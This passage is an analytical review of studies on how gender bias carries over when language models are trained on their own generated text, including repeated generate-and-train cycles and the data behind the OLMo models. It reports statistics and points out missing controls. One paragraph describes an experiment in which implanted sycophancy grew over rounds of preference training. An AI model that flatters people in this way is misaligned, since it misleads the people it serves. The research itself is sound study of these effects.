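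Across four Qwen3 models, the salary gap generally widened with model size, though by less at each step, and women's share of hires fell at every size. This is evidence against the idea that a somewhat larger model would resist the effect. However, the models range only from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and all come from one developer, so the results are not enough to predict what happens in models with hundreds of billions.

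Li and colleagues conclude that bias inheritance is consistent across models, although its direction varies. That conclusion depends on counting a shift in either direction as inheritance. Almost any fine-tuning changes a model's recommendations somewhat, so few results could count against the claim. A stricter test would require predicting the direction beforehand, for instance from the number of women in the generated text or from the model's existing preferences. Neither predicts all the results. Llama's neutral text contained more women, but its salaries shifted towards men, and GPT-4o-mini's two changes related differently to its existing preferences.

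### What the comparison with human text leaves out

The baseline in the Llama experiment is the same model trained on 3,600 human-written biographies, which is a good control for the general effects of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can widen the gender gap even without generated text. When Proskurina and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on human biographies alone, the typical gap between women and men across 28 professions rose from 10.3 to 13.2 points. Without a baseline trained on human text, researchers would have attributed that increase to the generated text as well.

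But replacing human biographies with generated ones changes several things at once. At a bias ratio of 50 per cent, the model loses 1,800 human examples, gains 1,800 generated ones and learns from two styles of writing. Training on the remaining 1,800 human biographies alone would show how much of the effect comes from having less human text. Asking Llama to paraphrase human biographies without altering the facts would help isolate the effect of style, because the careers and the numbers of women and men would stay the same.

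The most important missing control is generated text with the gender bias removed. A researcher could generate equal numbers of biographies of women and men, then add a gender-swapped copy of each so that every career appears once with a woman and once with a man. If accuracy for women still fell, something other than gender bias in the text would be responsible. Without this control, the experiment shows the effect of training on generated biographies, but not that their gender bias causes it.

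In a similar test, Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025) found that adding gender-swapped versions of generated texts reduced bias in their downstream task by 91 per cent on average (*Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*). This suggests that synthetic text can be far less harmful when it treats gender symmetrically. Their data and task differ from Li and colleagues', so the result doesn't show how the same change would have affected Llama.

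#### Averages that hide professions

Li and colleagues average accuracy over six professions, so gaps in opposite directions can cancel out. Proskurina and colleagues report a separate gap for each profession. They trained their model to predict the biographies word by word rather than to answer questions about them. In the table, a positive number means the model recognised men more often. The last two columns show results after one round of training on continuations of human biographies or on text generated from human examples.

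| Profession | Before training | Human text | Continuations | Text from examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architect | 2.9 | 4.5 | 5.9 | 5.0 |
| Dentist | −4.8 | −2.3 | −0.9 | −0.5 |
| Nurse | −3.9 | −8.8 | −7.0 | −18.8 |
| Painter | −0.7 | −2.2 | −4.6 | −1.5 |
| Professor | 23.2 | 21.7 | 23.3 | 23.7 |
| Software engineer | −7.8 | −5.0 | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| Plain average | 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.4 | 1.4 |

With text generated from examples, the average gap is almost the same as with human text, but the gap favouring women nurses grew by 10 points and the gap favouring women software engineers disappeared. Li and colleagues' averages could hide changes of this size. Their six professions are also too few to show whether gaps tend to grow in the direction of stereotypes.

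Proskurina and colleagues measured the gap between women and men across all 28 professions without letting opposite gaps cancel out. It was 13.2 points after fine-tuning on human text, 15.8 after fine-tuning on generated continuations, and 16.4 after fine-tuning on text generated from examples. This supports the claim that generated biographies can increase unequal treatment, but it doesn't confirm the finding that women lose accuracy and men gain it, because the measure also rises when gaps favoring women widen.

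Gaps for individual professions were also unstable. In another version of the first round, Proskurina and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the model on continuations, instead of further training the copy they had trained on human text. This changed the gap for nurses from −7.0 to −27.2 points and the gap for professors from 23.3 to 41.9. Because changing the starting model can move a gap by about 20 points, a single training run is weak evidence about any one profession.

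#### What the significance tests cover

Li and colleagues report a p-value of about 0.000008 for the change in accuracy for men, and a far smaller one for women. A small p-value means the result would be surprising if there were no real effect. But the tests pool different prompts and bias ratios, and the paper doesn't describe repeated training runs.

Seven kinds of prompt and four bias ratios above zero make 28 conditions, all compared with the same baseline run. Suppose that women's accuracy varies by about one point between training runs by chance, and that the baseline run happened to score one point too high. The other 28 results would then average one point below the baseline, even if generated text had no effect. A test that treated the 28 results as independent would put the standard error of their average at $1/\sqrt{28}$, or 0.19 points, so the difference would be more than five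 standard errors, with a p-value of about 0.00001. Training several baseline models with different random seeds would show whether the original baseline score was unusually high.

The tests also compare men's results with women's. If they compare average accuracy or salary, the difference could be significant even at a bias ratio of zero, because the model already recognised women more often and recommended higher salaries for men. A test of bias inheritance needs to measure whether the generated text changed that difference. The hiring tests for Llama compare candidates from different cultures, such as Arabic and Spanish, and the paper reports no such test between women and men.

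Repeated runs would be especially useful for hiring. If a model's true rate of choosing Spanish men is 12.5 per cent, the share in 360 choices has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points. The rate may also depend on the particular names. Li and colleagues drew one name from each group but don't make clear whether they drew new names for each of the 60 repetitions. If they reused the same names, a preference for "Javier" over "Ahmed" could look like a preference between cultures.

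#### Older models and their own text

Meta's Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini came out in 2024, and the DeepSeek and Qwen3 models followed in the first half of 2025. By late 2026, developers were using newer models with different post-training, which might change both the biographies that models generate and how models respond to fine-tuning on them. Models of similar age gave different results, which is a reason not to assume that newer ones would behave like Llama.

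In the main experiments, each model was trained on text it had generated itself. Li and colleagues leave preference training and training on other models' text to future work. A direct test would be to train several downstream models on biographies from several generators and check whether each model's output becomes more like that of the generator whose biographies it was trained on.

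## Experiments that repeat the cycle of generating and training

In the main experiments by Li and colleagues, each model wrote biographies once and trained on them once. Developers can repeat the cycle, with each new model writing training text for the next. A small change in bias could then grow with every round, settle at some level or fade. Three experiments have repeated some version of the cycle and measured gender bias, and their conclusions appear to conflict.

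The best-known danger of repeating this cycle is model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that it usually appears within a few rounds when developers add too little new human text. According to work summarised in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026), the damage stays bounded if developers keep all earlier data and add to it, but can grow without limit if each round's text replaces the last. A model could become more biased without collapsing, or the reverse, so an experiment needs to measure both.

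### Growing or settling

Let $b_t$ be the bias after $t$ rounds, on whatever scale the researcher uses. If every round multiplies the bias by the same factor $r$, then

$$b_{t+1} = r\,b_t, \qquad \text{so} \qquad b_t = r^t\, b_0.$$

With $r$ above 1, the bias compounds like interest on a debt. Alternatively, each round might pull the bias towards some level $b^*$:

$$b_{t+1} = b_t + k\,(b^* - b_t), \qquad \text{so} \qquad b_t = b^* + (1-k)^t\,(b_0 - b^*).$$

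Here $k$ is the share of the remaining distance that one round covers. The table compares the two rules, using invented values of $r = 1.15$, $k = 0.3$ and $b^* = 12$.

| Round | Multiplying, from 8 | Settling, from 8 | Multiplying, from 27 | Settling, from 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 27.0 | 27.0 |
| 1 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 31.1 | 22.5 |
| 2 | 10.6 | 10.0 | 35.7 | 19.4 |
| 3 | 12.2 | 10.6 | 41.1 | 17.1 |
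| 5 | 16.1 | 11.3 | 54.3 | 14.5 |

When the bias starts low, the two rules give the same result after one round and differ by only about 1.5 points after three, so a bias that rises for a few rounds is weak evidence of compounding. When it starts high, the results differ from the first round, because the bias rises under one rule and falls under the other. A researcher should therefore start the same model both above and below the suspected level.

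More rounds also make it easier to tell the rules apart. Suppose scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. With the low start, a researcher would need about 13 runs of three rounds to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing the rules, but only two runs of five rounds.

Sampling at a low temperature could compound bias. Suppose 70 per cent of the nurses in a model's text are women, a single word determines each nurse's gender, and each new model learns the distribution of its predecessor's text perfectly. Sampling at temperature $T$ then multiplies the log-odds that a nurse is a woman by $1/T$ in each round. With $T = 0.7$, women's share rises to 77 per cent after one round, 85 after two and 92 after three. With $T = 1$, it stays at 70 per cent on average.

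*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives a similar example with photographs of female health workers, two thirds of whom are nurses and the rest doctors. If the photographs give no clue to a woman's job, a model that samples its labels will keep labeling two thirds of the women as nurses. A model that always chooses the most likely label will label all of them as nurses, and the next model will train on those labels.

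Fresh human text can turn growth into settling. Suppose each round trains a new copy of the same model on a mixture in which the generated share is $\gamma$, and training leaves the model more biased than the mixture by a fixed amount $\delta$. If the human text has bias $h$, then

$$b_{t+1} = (1-\gamma)\,h + \gamma\, b_t + \delta.$$

This is the settling rule with $k = 1-\gamma$ and $b^* = h + \delta/(1-\gamma)$. If $\delta$ is 2 points, the bias settles 4 points above that of the human text when half the mixture is generated, and 20 points above it when 90 per cent is generated. Without any human text, the bias rises by 2 points every round and never settles.

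Taori and Hashimoto proved a bound of the same form for a dataset that keeps its old examples and gains $m$ human-labelled and $n$ model-labelled ones each round. If the model's bias never differs from that of its training data by more than $\delta$, it can't differ from that of the original human data by more than $\delta(m+n)/m$, however many rounds there are.

### Rounds with half the text from human writers

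In each round of their experiment, Li and colleagues sampled 3,600 human-written biographies and mixed them with text from the neutral prompt at a bias ratio of 50 per cent. After a single round, the model's recommended salaries had risen for both men and women, but over repeated rounds they rose for men and fell for women. The model also chose fewer and fewer candidates with Arabic names and more with Spanish names.

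Accuracy at recognising professions fell for both women and men, although one round of generated text had raised it for men. Li and colleagues conclude that the bias accumulates, spreads and eventually harms the majority group too. They suggest that the model comes to rely too heavily on certain features or on its earlier mistakes.

A fall in accuracy for everyone is weak evidence of gender bias, because a model that is getting worse overall would show the same pattern. To rule this out, the researchers would need a control model trained for the same number of rounds on human text alone, and they don't report one. When Proskurina and colleagues ran such a control with a different model, its accuracy at recognising professions eventually fell too.

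The salary results are stronger, since a general decline wouldn't obviously move men's and women's salaries in opposite directions. The reported p-values are 0.0035 for women's salaries and 0.038 for men's. But each round depends on the one before, so a test that treats the rounds as separate observations overstates the significance of chance drift. Running several independent sequences of rounds would give a more reliable answer.

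With half the text human-written in every round, the formula above predicts that bias will settle quickly. Each round covers half the remaining distance, so the bias would be 87.5 per cent of the way to its final level after three rounds. If the salary gap kept widening well beyond that point, one of the formula's assumptions must be wrong, most likely the assumption that every round trains a new copy of the model. Li and colleagues don't specify whether they did this or kept training the same copy, whose parameters would carry the effects of all earlier rounds.

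### "Fairness collapse"

Proskurina and colleagues tested both arrangements. They use the term "fairness collapse" for a rise in bias that comes before the usual signs of model collapse. They first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on 27,752 human-written biographies, about 990 from each of 28 professions. They then ran five rounds of generating and training.

In the continuing version, each round trained the latest model further. In the restarting version, the latest model only wrote the text, and a copy of a fixed earlier model trained on it. Both versions discarded the text from previous rounds. The researchers ran each version with both prompting methods, one using the opening of a human biography and the other using three sample biographies.

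The table shows the typical equal-opportunity gap across the 28 professions, in percentage points.

| Round | Human text only | Continuing, openings | Continuing, samples | Restarting, openings | Restarting, samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 17.5 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 11.3 | 15.4 | 18.8 | 17.4 | 16.4 |
| 3 | 12.4 | 15.9 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 18.2 |
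| 4 | 12.6 | 20.4 | 13.9 | 18.3 | 19.7 |
| 5 | – | 19.4 | 13.5 | 17.9 | 18.9 |

Round 0 is the model after its first training on human text, which had already raised the gap from 10.3. The human-only model then kept training on the same biographies. It trained five times in all, so its column ends one round earlier than the others.

Generated text produced a larger gap than human text in every round that allows a comparison. The openings often contain a pronoun, so the human-only model trained on text about people of largely the same genders as the models trained on continuations. The numbers of women and men therefore can't easily explain why the gap grew with continuations but not with human text. A more likely cause is something the model wrote after the opening.

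The evidence that bias keeps growing is weaker. Across the four versions, the gap rose by an average of 3.3 points in the first round but only 0.9 points more over the next four rounds, with changes in those later rounds ranging from a fall of 2.9 to a rise of 3.5. This pattern fits the settling rule, with $k$ close to 1, better than it fits compounding.

#### Which professions changed

The continuing version with openings shows the largest overall rise, but the gap barely changed in rounds 2 and 3 and then jumped by 4.5 points in round 4. Part of that jump came from physicians, for whom the gap rose from 5.1 points to 43.7 in round 4 and fell to 11.8 a round later. If the gap for physicians had stayed at 5.1, the overall figure in round 4 would have been 18.6 instead of 20.4.

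Other professions changed more steadily. The test offers only two answers, so the gaps also show which wrong answer the model gave. Before any training on biographies, the model mistook women and men attorneys for paralegals almost equally often. It made this mistake 20.5 percentage points more often for women after the first training on human text, and 49 points more often after five rounds. Over the same period, the gap between male and female nurses mistaken for physicians grew from 9 points to 43, with men mistaken more often, and the gap for women professors mistaken for teachers grew from 22 points to 31.

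Proskurina and colleagues conclude that repeated training strengthens the associations already in the human biographies. These three professions fit that conclusion, but others don't. About two thirds of the filmmakers in *Bias in Bios* are men, yet the gap in favour of women filmmakers grew from 2.6 to 28.7 points. The gap in favour of male surgeons disappeared, and the gap in favour of male rappers shrank from 15.3 to 5.3 points.

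#### Whether bias rose before ability fell

Proskurina and colleagues point out that perplexity kept improving while the gap grew. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. It fell from 16.1 to 10.6 in the continuing version with openings. But the researchers measured it on each round's own training data, so the fall may mean only that the text had become more predictable. If a model wrote the same biography every time, for example, the next model trained on its output would have very low perplexity. Perplexity on human biographies that the model had never seen would have been a better check for collapse.

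The other indicator is MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25 per cent. In the same version, the score dropped from 42.1 to 33.8 per cent by round 4. The human-only model dropped to 34.6 per cent after being trained the same number of times. Most of this loss therefore comes from repeatedly training a small model on biographies, whoever wrote them.

In the first round, the gap grew by 2.7 points while the MMLU score hardly changed. The jump in round 4, however, came after the score had already fallen by 6.6 points. The restarting versions better support the idea that bias can rise without a collapse, because their MMLU scores stayed between 37 and 42 per cent while their gaps ranged from 14 to 20 points.

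A shrinking gap can also mean that the model is getting worse. In the continuing version with sample biographies, the gap peaked at 18.8 points in round 2 and was back to 13.5 by round 5. Meanwhile, the MMLU score fell to 24.6 per cent, no better than guessing, and accuracy at recognising professions fell from 80 to 72 per cent. A model that guessed every profession at random would have no gap, because it would be equally inaccurate for women and men.

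#### Other measures of bias

Proskurina and colleagues also compared how well the model predicts the words of women's and men's biographies in each profession. The average difference grew from 0.093 to 0.106 in the continuing version with openings, which they cite as further evidence of amplification. In the human-only model, it grew from 0.093 to 0.103, so generated text explains little of the change. More than three quarters of the difference comes from one profession, fashion and art models.

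Two benchmarks built from stereotyped sentences gave different results. On SoFA, which measures how much the probability of a stereotyped phrase depends on the gender term in it, the same version's score rose in every round, from 0.51 to 1.02. This is the study's clearest case of sustained growth, but the researchers report no SoFA scores for the human-only model, so the growth could come from repeated training alone. On CrowS-Pairs, which measures how often the model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped of two sentences, the share fluctuated and fell slightly overall, from 57.8 to 55.6 per cent.

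#### The restarting model

The paper is unclear about which model the restarting version restarted from, describing it in one place as the original Qwen model and in another as the model already trained on human biographies. If it was the trained model, both versions followed the same procedure in round 1 and should have given similar results.

With sample biographies, the first-round gaps are identical in 23 of the 28 professions, which suggests that the researchers used the same generated text and nearly the same model for both versions. With openings, the gaps differed, by 20 points for nurses. Either the two versions with openings had different starting models, or the same procedure can give very different results when repeated. If the procedure varies that much, much of the movement in the table could be chance.

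### Prompting a model with its own output

Kattamuri and colleagues repeated the generating step without any training, so the model's parameters stayed the same. They gave Google's Gemma-2-2b-it, an open model with about 2 billion parameters, 50 short instructions such as "Describe the responsibilities of a nurse". The model produced five new texts from each instruction, then five from each of those texts, and then five more from each of those. The three rounds produced 250, 1,250 and 6,250 texts.

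The researchers used 12 occupations associated with women, 12 associated with men and 20 neutral prompts to make three sets of starting instructions, with low, medium and high target levels of bias. They measured the bias of each generation in two ways. A rule-based score gives the share of gendered texts that pair a pronoun with an occupation stereotyped for that gender, such as "she" with "nurse". An embedding score uses a program that turns each text into a list of numbers. A text counts as biased if its numbers are much closer to the average for instructions about one gender's occupations than to the average for the other's.

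| Starting set | Score | Start | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Embedding | 0.080 | 0.112 | 0.120 | 0.109 |
| Medium | Embedding | 0.180 | 0.144 | 0.138 | 0.134 |
| High | Embedding | 0.273 | 0.241 | 0.226 | 0.203 |
| Low | Rule-based | 0.200 | 0.167 | 0.267 | 0.342 |
| Medium | Rule-based | 0.467 | 0.560 | 0.557 | 0.579 |
| High | Rule-based | 0.542 | 0.545 | 0.542 | 0.535 |

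The embedding score rose by 36 per cent for the low set and fell by 26 per cent for both the medium and high sets. Kattamuri and colleagues infer that the model returns to an equilibrium between 0.11 and 0.13 from any starting point.

The experiment is well designed to test this because it starts both above and below the supposed equilibrium. But the high set ended at 0.203, far outside the range. If the equilibrium is 0.12, the high set's distance from it fell from 0.153 to 0.083, or by about 18 per cent per generation. At that rate, the set would need another ten or eleven generations to reach 0.13. The data are about equally consistent with slow movement towards 0.12, an equilibrium near 0.2 for that set, and no equilibrium at all. The difference between the high and low sets did shrink, from 0.193 to 0.094, which is good evidence against compounding on this score.

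The 36 per cent rise is also small in absolute terms. The share of biased texts goes from 8 to 10.9 per cent, a difference equivalent to about one and a half of the original 50 instructions. The estimate is less precise than one based on 6,250 independent texts would be, because the final texts belong to only 50 families of 125, and texts in the same family probably resemble each other.

A bigger problem is that the embedding score may respond to a text's subject as well as its gender bias. Its reference points are instructions about occupations, so a text about hospital wards might count as biased without mentioning a woman or a man. Some of the apparent decay in bias may therefore come from chains drifting away from the original occupations, for example from nurses to healthcare and then to time management.

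The rule-based score, which does depend on pronouns, rose by 71 per cent for the low set and 24 per cent for the medium set, and hardly changed for the high set. These scores could also be approaching an equilibrium, but one near 0.55, about where the high set started. The medium set's texts became more biased on this score even though they became less biased on the other.

In another test, a simple classifier learned to predict gender associations from the texts' embeddings. The bias score was the difference between the probabilities it gave to male and female. The score was 0.424 for the text descended from the low set, 0.140 for the medium set and 0.057 for the high set, the reverse of the sets' starting order. The classifier is not a language model, so the result is weak evidence of how a downstream model would write about or treat women and men.

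### Why the results differ

The three experiments repeated different things:

| Experiment | What each round changed | Human text in each round | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | The text and the model | Half the training examples | Accuracy, salaries and hiring |
| Proskurina and colleagues, openings | The text and the model | About half of each biography | Gap in recognising professions |
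| Proskurina and colleagues, samples | The text and the model | Only the examples in the prompt | Gap in recognising professions |
| Kattamuri and colleagues | The text only | None after the start | Wording and subject of the text |

There is a theoretical reason to expect the output to settle when only the text changes and the model stays the same. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) describes a result from cognitive science about chains in which each learner learns from the previous learner's output. If the learners all start with the same expectations and update their beliefs by the rules of probability, the chain gradually loses the information it began with and ends up reflecting those expectations. Prompting an unchanged model with its own output is a similar process, though a language model may not follow those rules exactly. Any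 equilibrium would then depend on the model and the prompt.

Training can change the expectations, so the level at which the text settles may move from round to round. The findings are compatible because Gemma's text could settle at one level while the model's parameters stay the same, then at a higher level after the model has trained on that text.

The amount of human text in the training data explains less of the bias than the theory of model collapse would suggest. Li and colleagues added new human biographies in every round and still reported a widening salary gap. In the restarting versions of the experiment by Proskurina and colleagues, the model wrote all the training text when given sample biographies and about half when given openings. After five rounds, the gap was only one point higher with sample biographies than with openings.

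Whether each round restarts from the initial model or continues from the previous one may matter more, according to an experiment on traits other than gender. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models traits such as sycophancy or a superstitious optimism, then repeatedly trained models on text that their predecessors had written. When each round of ordinary fine-tuning restarted from the initial model, the traits mostly stayed the same or faded. In a version that used documents instead of conversations for training, a trait grew by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in only 12 of 270 trials.

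Traits grew reliably when the researchers switched to preference training and continued from the latest model. Each round taught the model to prefer its predecessor's answers to the initial model's, so every round pushed it in the same direction. Restarting from the initial model mostly stopped the growth. This supports the idea that continuing from the latest model is riskier than restarting, but Proskurina and colleagues used next-word training, which does not push the model away from the initial one in this way.

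The comparison with gender is also limited because Roe and colleagues implanted the traits, so restarting gave them a model that largely lacked the implanted trait. A model that already associates nursing with women would still do so after a restart. Roe and colleagues also cite earlier work by Wang and colleagues in which GPT-2, a language model from 2019, became more politically biased as it was trained repeatedly on articles it had written.

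Roe and colleagues' results are a strong reason to repeat any experiment of this kind. They took cases in which a trait had grown during ordinary fine-tuning and ran each one ten more times, changing only the random seed. The growth recurred in five of the ten runs for sycophancy and in none for superstitious optimism. When they also retrained the model that first received the trait, the growth never recurred. Growth in a single sequence of rounds, such as the jump to 20.4 points in round 4, could also fail to recur if the experiment were repeated.

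Researchers could separate the effects of re-prompting and retraining by using the same text for both. They could fine-tune a fresh copy of Gemma on each generation of texts from the experiment by Kattamuri and colleagues, test all the copies on the same human-written biographies, and repeat the training with several seeds. If the equal-opportunity gap rose while the embedding score fell, the studies would disagree largely because they measure bias differently.

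## Tracing gender through the training data of open models

Li, Proskurina, Kattamuri and their colleagues built small datasets for their experiments and knew what went into them. Developers of widely used models train on far more text, and few of them publish it. The Allen Institute for AI, however, releases the training data for its OLMo models and a copy of the model after each stage of training. Researchers can therefore count women and men in both the data and the model's output and look for a connection.

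### Four stages of one model

*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, by Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, compares four versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3: the base model and the versions after supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. Preference training takes two answers to a prompt and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse.

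The researchers asked each version for life stories of up to 300 words about people in 15 occupations, with and without a university degree. They used four temperatures and collected 19,200 stories, half from prompts that stated the person's gender and half from prompts that left it out. Another language model, Flan-T5, then labelled the person in each story female, male or neither. Its label matched the stated gender in 90.5 per cent of the stories whose prompts stated one. Counting pronouns would not have worked for 15.9 per cent of those stories, which were in the first person and contained no gendered pronoun.

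When the prompt didn't specify gender, women became more common after post-training. The table gives the odds of a female character (women divided by men) relative to the base model. The last column converts these relative odds into the share of women for an occupation in which the base model writes equal numbers of women and men.

| Version | Odds relative to base | 95% confidence interval | Women, if the base model writes 50% |
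|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | – | 50% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.31 | 1.72 to 3.11 | 70% |
| Preference training | 2.77 | 1.65 to 4.65 | 73% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.14 | 2.14 to 4.62 | 76% |

Most of the rise came with supervised fine-tuning, but the prompt changed at the same point, so some of the rise could come from the wording. A base model can't follow instructions, so the researchers gave it a text to continue, ending with words such as "The nurse is". They told the other three versions to write a story. Those three shared a prompt, and the odds rose by a further 36 per cent from the first to the last. That rise is less certain, since the intervals overlap widely and the paper reports no direct test between those stages.

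Both prompts also asked the model to "fill in any missing details (for example: name, gender, ethnicity)". Like the gender field in van der Linden and colleagues' profiles, this instruction signals to the model that gender matters, so the results may not hold for prompts that don't mention gender.

Post-training made female characters more common, but the ranking of occupations by share of women remained stereotyped. Compared with artists, the odds of a female character were 8.2 times as high for secretaries and 7.4 times as high for nurses, but 0.23 times as high for engineers and 0.006 times as high for carpenters. The next table applies these ratios to a hypothetical base model that writes 60 per cent of its artists as women.

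| Occupation | Women, base model | Women, after all three stages |
|---|---|---|
| Secretary | 92% | 97% |
| Artist | 60% | 82% |
| Engineer | 26% | 52% |
| Carpenter | 1% | 3% |

Such a model would go from writing mostly male engineers to writing as many women as men, but would still write almost no women carpenters. The regression behind these ratios assumes that the gap between two occupations is the same at every stage, so it can't show by itself that the stereotypes survived. The separate shares for each occupation and version are better evidence that they did, because the most male-dominated occupations remained the least likely to have women.

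### When the prompt states gender

Gadhia and colleagues measured how varied the descriptions were in stories with a stated gender. They turned each story into a list of numbers that represents its content, then averaged the distances between stories from the same prompt. The table shows variety in standard deviations, with the base model's stories about men set at zero.

| Version | Stories about men | Stories about women | More varied |
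|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 0.23 | Women, by 0.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.99 | 0.49 | Men, by 0.50 |
| Preference training | 0.69 | 0.25 | Men, by 0.44 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.84 | 0.35 | Men, by 0.49 |

The base model told more varied stories about women than about men, and post-training reversed this. Variety increased for men at every later stage. For women, the increase over the base model was statistically significant only after supervised fine-tuning. A developer who asked the finished model for equal numbers of women and men would get a dataset balanced in number, but the women in it would resemble one another more than the men would. It is unclear from the standard deviations whether a reader would notice the difference.

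The difference in variety depended on whether the prompt stated the character's gender. When it did not, and the researchers sorted the stories by the character's gender afterward, post-training increased variety about as much for women as for men. If stating the gender made no difference, a contrast this large between the two kinds of prompt would occur by chance less than once in ten million times. This is evidence that stating the gender can itself change the description.

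Gender had less influence than occupation on how favourably the stories portrayed people. On a measure of this called regard, teachers and mechanics differed by 2.15 standard deviations, while women in the base model's stories scored 0.20 standard deviations higher than men.

### Counting words in the fine-tuning data

Since the largest jump came with supervised fine-tuning, the researchers looked for its cause in Dolci-Instruct-SFT, the roughly 2.1 million prompts and answers used to train this version. They counted 2,412,130 female words, such as "she", "mother" and "queen", and 2,239,724 male ones. This female surplus of 7.7 per cent is too small to explain why the odds of a female character more than doubled. They also had a classifier label the gender of people mentioned by occupation, and most of these mentions were male, the opposite of the model's shift towards female characters.

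Gadhia and colleagues are right that these counts don't explain the shift, but the classifier processed only the users' side of each conversation, not the answers that the model learned to write. If users ask about "an engineer and his boss" and the answers include invented women engineers, the counts would still show a male lean.

The word lists are imprecise too. The researchers mention "miss" and "pop", which have meanings unrelated to gender. The female list also contains "ms", which in computer code usually stands for milliseconds, and this dataset contains a lot of code.

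Even with more accurate word lists, a total for millions of conversations would be a poor measure of bias in any one kind of request. Suppose the data contained 1,000 short life stories with ten gendered words each, and 80 per cent of the people in them were women. Those stories would contain 8,000 female and 2,000 male words. The extra 6,000 female words would add less than 0.3 percentage points to the surplus, yet the stories could largely determine what the model writes when someone asks for a life story.

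Conversely, text that has nothing to do with work can supply many gendered words. *Olmo 3* reports that a set of 57,819 examples, examined while preparing prompts for reinforcement learning, mentioned Natsuki, Monika, Sayori and Yuri, four girls from one video game, 4,560 times. Only two other characters appeared more than 60 times. The developers filtered that set, but if similar fan fiction remains among the 302,406 fine-tuning prompts from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with chatbots, it would add female words without linking women to any occupation.

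The researchers also left an entire dataset out of the check. According to *Olmo 3*, the developers started this round of fine-tuning from a model they had already fine-tuned on reasoning examples, not from the base model. The odds ratio of 2.31 therefore covers two rounds of fine-tuning, but the researchers counted words for only the second.

### The first OLMo

In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) had earlier traced gender through the first OLMo. They started with its pre-training data, Dolma, which contains about 3 trillion words and word-pieces. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 documents and counted the gendered words in sentences that mention the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. Homemaker had the highest female share, at 84.8 per cent.

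They then collected over 3 million texts from the base model, a version after supervised fine-tuning and a version after preference training. The table gives the average difference, in percentage points, between the female share of the model's texts and that of Dolma.

| Occupations | Base | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sectors | −8.5 | +10.5 | +27.1 |
| Life and social science | −5.4 | +31.6 | +51.8 |
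| Architecture and engineering | −7.1 | +20.7 | +50.9 |
| Construction and extraction | −7.3 | +4.9 | +10.0 |

As with Olmo 3, the model's text included many more women in some professions and far fewer in manual trades after post-training. This pattern is less likely to be an accident of one training run because it appears in two generations of the model. However, the comparison has the same weakness as before, because the base model received sentences to continue while the post-trained versions received instructions.

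In most occupations, the first OLMo base model wrote about women less often than their share of the workforce would predict, while the Olmo 3 base model wrote about them more often than predicted. The reason for this difference is unclear because the models had different training data and only Olmo 3's prompt asked the model to supply a gender.

Thaler and colleagues conclude that the first base model amplified the male skew of its training data, but their method could have produced some of that amplification. They counted every gendered word in Dolma, whereas they discarded any generated text that contained both male and female words. Suppose each generated text mentions two people, and each person independently has a 40 per cent chance of being a woman. Both are women in 16 per cent of the texts and both are men in 36 per cent. Discarding the mixed texts reduces women's share to 16 / 52,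 or 31 per cent, a drop of nine points. When women's share is above 50 per cent, discarding mixed texts raises it, which would exaggerate the surplus of women in the later versions. The rule has no effect on texts about a single person, so the size of the distortion depends on how often the model wrote about several people.

The post-training data also leaned male. In the fine-tuning set, the Tulu 2 mix, 61 per cent of the gendered words near occupations were male. The preference data, UltraFeedback, leaned male by an average of 12.8 per cent in the accepted answers and 20.4 per cent in the rejected ones. The fine-tuning data was closer to balance than Dolma, and the model wrote about women more often after training on it.

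### How much of the data models wrote

These findings are relevant to synthetic data only to the extent that language models wrote the datasets. None of the papers reports the overall share written by models, but the descriptions of the sources give a rough idea of it.

| Dataset | Stage | Who wrote the answers or documents | Gender count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma | Pre-training, first OLMo | Mainly people | 28 of 220 occupations lean female |
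| Tulu 2 mix | Fine-tuning, first OLMo | People and models | 39% female near occupations |
| UltraFeedback | Preference training, first OLMo | Models | Male lean, stronger in rejected answers |
| Dolci Think SFT | First fine-tuning, Olmo 3 | Almost entirely models | None |
| Dolci Instruct SFT | Second fine-tuning, Olmo 3 | Mostly models | Female words 7.7% more common; occupations lean male |
| Dolci Instruct DPO | Preference training, Olmo 3 | Models | None |

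The first round of fine-tuning in *Olmo 3* used reasoning and answers from Alibaba's QwQ-32B and from DeepSeek R1, and R1 wrote the answers to general chat and safety prompts. About 72 per cent of that dataset is mathematics, science and code. For the second round, the developers replaced answers by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1. Three sources of largely human-written text, Aya, FLAN and OpenAssistant, supply 197,100 of the 2.15 million prompts in that round. If the developers kept the original answers, people wrote about 9 per cent of the answers and models wrote most of the rest.

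Synthetic text is therefore a plausible source of the shift in Olmo 3, but the only evidence so far is the amount of it in the training data. An easy further test would be to give Gadhia and colleagues' prompts to GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. If Olmo 3 inherited its preference for women from these models, its share of women in each occupation should have moved towards theirs.

### What pairs of answers teach

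Preference training can push a model towards women even if both sets of answers are mostly about men. The usual method, direct preference optimization, takes a prompt $x$ with a preferred answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$. It adjusts the model $p_\theta$ to reduce

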